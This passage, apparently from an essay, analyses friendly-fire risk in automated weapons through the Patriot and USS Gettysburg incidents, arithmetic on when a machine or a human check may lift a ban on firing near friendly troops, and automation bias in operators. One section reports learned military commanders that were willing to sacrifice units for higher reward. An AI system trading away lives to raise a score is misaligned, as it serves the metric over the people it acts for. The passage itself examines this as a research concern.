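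Patriot's record looks much worse per engagement than per sortie. US batteries made 11 engagements, and two of them, or 18 per cent, were against friendly aircraft. But coalition aircraft flew about 41,000 sorties, so Patriot shot down only about one friendly flight in 20,000. The share of engagements against friendly aircraft was high despite that low rate because there were only nine enemy missiles to engage.

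The automation also had benefits. Patriot engaged all nine missiles that threatened the areas it defended, and none caused damage or killed coalition troops. The board wanted operators to have more control, but accepted that defending against heavy missile attacks would require a largely automatic design.

In the Red Sea in December 2024, people made the decision to fire and still got it wrong. The cruiser USS *Gettysburg* fired two missiles at US Navy F/A-18s returning to the carrier *Harry S. Truman*, hours after the carrier's aircraft attacked Houthi forces in Yemen. One missile destroyed a jet, but both crew members ejected and survived. The other passed one or two aircraft lengths behind a second jet. The cruiser's crew had mistaken the first jet for a Houthi anti-ship missile, according to The War Zone's *How USS Gettysburg Ended Up Shooting Down A Navy F/A-18 Super Hornet*.

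The Navy's investigators judged the captain's decision "wrong when measured against the totality of information" he had. The cruiser's identification system and data link had been failing for weeks, and the sailors on watch did not know the identification system was down. Breaking Defense (2025) reports that investigators also faulted the crew for relying too much on the ship's technology and for not voicing concerns. The Navy also blames too little joint training and poor cohesion (U.S. Fleet Forces Command, *Navy releases Harry S. Truman Carrier Strike Group investigations*, 2025). The *Gettysburg* had spent only seven of the previous 45 days with the carrier's group.

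Two later cases remain unresolved. CENTCOM's *Three U.S. F-15s Involved in Friendly Fire Incident in Kuwait; Pilots Safe* (2026) reports that Kuwaiti air defences mistakenly shot down three US F-15Es on March 2, 2026, during attacks by Iranian aircraft, missiles and drones. All six crew members survived. Air & Space Forces Magazine's *Kuwaiti F/A-18 Aircraft Suspected of Shooting Down US F-15s* cites unnamed sources who suspect a Kuwaiti fighter, but no official findings appear to be public. On December 4, a US F-16 was lost near the Strait of Hormuz. Iran claims that another F-16 shot it down, while the US military says only that it is investigating, according to Arab News' *Iran's military blames friendly fire for US F-16 crash*.

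### Commanders that learn from a score

A designer could drop the ban and let a trained controller decide what to sacrifice. US Army researchers Goecks, Waytowich and colleagues (2021) raised an early concern about this in *On games and simulators as a platform for development of artificial intelligence*. They trained artificial commanders in an adapted version of StarCraft II and in OpSim, a military simulator, and observed that the learned policies were "willing to sacrifice assets" for a higher reward, which a human commander might not accept.

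The scoring makes this unsurprising. In OpSim, the commander lost one point for each unit it lost and gained one for each enemy unit it destroyed, so giving up one unit to destroy two was a net gain of one point. In the StarCraft II version, the force lost 10 points for losing a unit and gained 10 for crossing a river. The researchers found it hard to balance a penalty for losses against the other goals.

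In Goecks and colleagues' own tests, however, the learned commander lost few units. Over 100 battles in OpSim, it lost 0.4 units on average, compared with about 4 for a commander that followed rules written by military experts, and it destroyed 8.4 enemy units instead of 5.4. It sent only its tanks and fighting vehicles into combat and kept its more vulnerable units back. The remark about sacrifice concerned losses to enemy fire. It describes an incentive, and they did not measure how often their commanders acted on it.

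The later studies of the StarCraft II tank and the simulated fighter aircraft come closer to the dilemma because their controllers could hit their own side. But neither study made a controller choose between killing one comrade and losing the whole force.

### A machine that decides when the ban no longer applies

Suppose instead that the designer keeps the ban but lets the tank fire whenever an emergency alarm goes off. In an invented example, one decision in 1,000 is a true emergency, in which firing saves 4.2 lives. The alarm detects 95 per cent of these emergencies. It also goes off by mistake in 2 per cent of the other decisions, and each false alarm kills one soldier who would have lived.

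In 1,000 decisions, the alarm detects 0.95 true emergencies on average and produces 0.02 × 999 ≈ 20 false ones, so only about one alarm in 22 is real. The exception saves 0.95 × 4.2 ≈ 4 lives and loses about 20 to false alarms. It would break even at a false-alarm rate of 4 ÷ 999, or about 0.4 per cent, because false alarms would then also lose about 4 lives.

The same condition is simpler in terms of *r*, the fraction of alarms that are real. Firing on every alarm saves lives on balance when 4.2*r* > 1 − *r*, or when *r* exceeds 1 ÷ 5.2, about 19 per cent. The threshold is this low because a justified shot saves 4.2 times as many lives as a mistaken one loses.

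The result depends heavily on how often emergencies occur. If one decision in 100 were an emergency, the same alarm with the same 2 per cent error rate would save about 40 lives per 1,000 decisions and lose 20. It would save as many lives as it lost at about one emergency in 200 decisions. An exception that is disastrous on an ordinary patrol could therefore save lives in a desperate defence, and engineers who tested it only in desperate battles would badly underestimate the harm it does elsewhere.

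To show with 95 per cent confidence that the false-alarm rate is below 0.4 per cent, engineers would need about 750 consecutive ordinary decisions without a false alarm. That is a modest number, but the result would hold only for conditions like those in the test, and an enemy will try to create others. Enemy troops who learned what sets off the alarm could stage a false emergency and make the tank shell its own side. An absolute ban would prevent this, although enemy troops could still shelter close to the tank's soldiers.

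### A human who authorises the shot

A person could check each alarm before the tank fires. Suppose they approve 90 per cent of the real alarms and 5 per cent of the false ones. Per 1,000 decisions, the exception then saves about 3.6 lives and loses 1. The table shows how many more lives each option loses than a perfect judge of emergencies would.

| Who may lift the ban | Extra lives lost per 1,000 decisions |
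|---|---|
| Nobody (absolute rule) | 4.2 |
| Machine, 2% false alarms | 20.2 |
| Machine, 0.4% false alarms | 4.2 |
| Machine, 0.1% false alarms | 1.2 |
| Human who checks the 2% machine, always in time | 1.6 |
| Human who checks the 2% machine, in time for half of the emergencies | 3.4 |
| Human who approves every alarm from the 2% machine | 20.2 |

Someone who only counts lives should therefore prefer the absolute rule to today's machine, which has 2 per cent false alarms, even if they don't believe that killing is worse than letting die. They should abandon the rule if engineers can cut false alarms to 0.1 per cent. Someone who thinks that an army must never kill its own soldiers would keep the rule in both cases.

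The human check helps only if the operator has an independent view of the situation. An operator who approves every real alarm must still reject at least four out of five false ones to break even. On the *Gettysburg*, what the crew knew came largely from the same failing systems, so human judgement added little protection. Hawley argues that soldiers should make the final decision to fire, but he does not count uncritical acceptance of the machine's advice as human control. Boredom would make such acceptance more likely. If the tank makes one decision a second, an alarm sounds about every 48 seconds, and 21 out of 22 are false. An operator might also start dismissing every alarm, which would make the rule absolute again.

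The person also needs enough time. With the approval rates above, the exception saves lives on balance only if approval arrives in time in at least 28 per cent of real emergencies, assuming that every mistaken approval causes a death. The StarCraft II battle lasts between five and nine seconds, so an operator who needs ten seconds to study the picture would miss the whole battle. Larger battles leave more time, but people under attack can use up much of it. Air Force Times' *Five minutes of chaos* (2025) reports that after the first word of the *Gettysburg*'s shots, the officer on watch for the carrier group gave no order to hold or cease fire for almost five minutes. Someone had already called "Stop shooting at us" over the radio. Stopping a mistaken attack differs from approving a desperate one, but both require a person to work out quickly who is where.

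Commanders can avoid some of this delay by deciding in advance. Defending infantry often plan "final protective fire", a barrier of shells just in front of their own positions, and name the leader who may call for it if the enemy is about to break through. A commander could similarly lift the tank's ban for a few minutes in a marked area, after warning the soldiers there by radio. In the United States, a tank that allowed this would probably still need senior review under Directive 3000.09. The commander would take responsibility for the risk by name, as in danger-close fire, and would have had time to think about it. But he would have to foresee where the emergency would arise, and if the soldiers moved or the attack failed early, the tank might shell them needlessly before anyone restored the ban.
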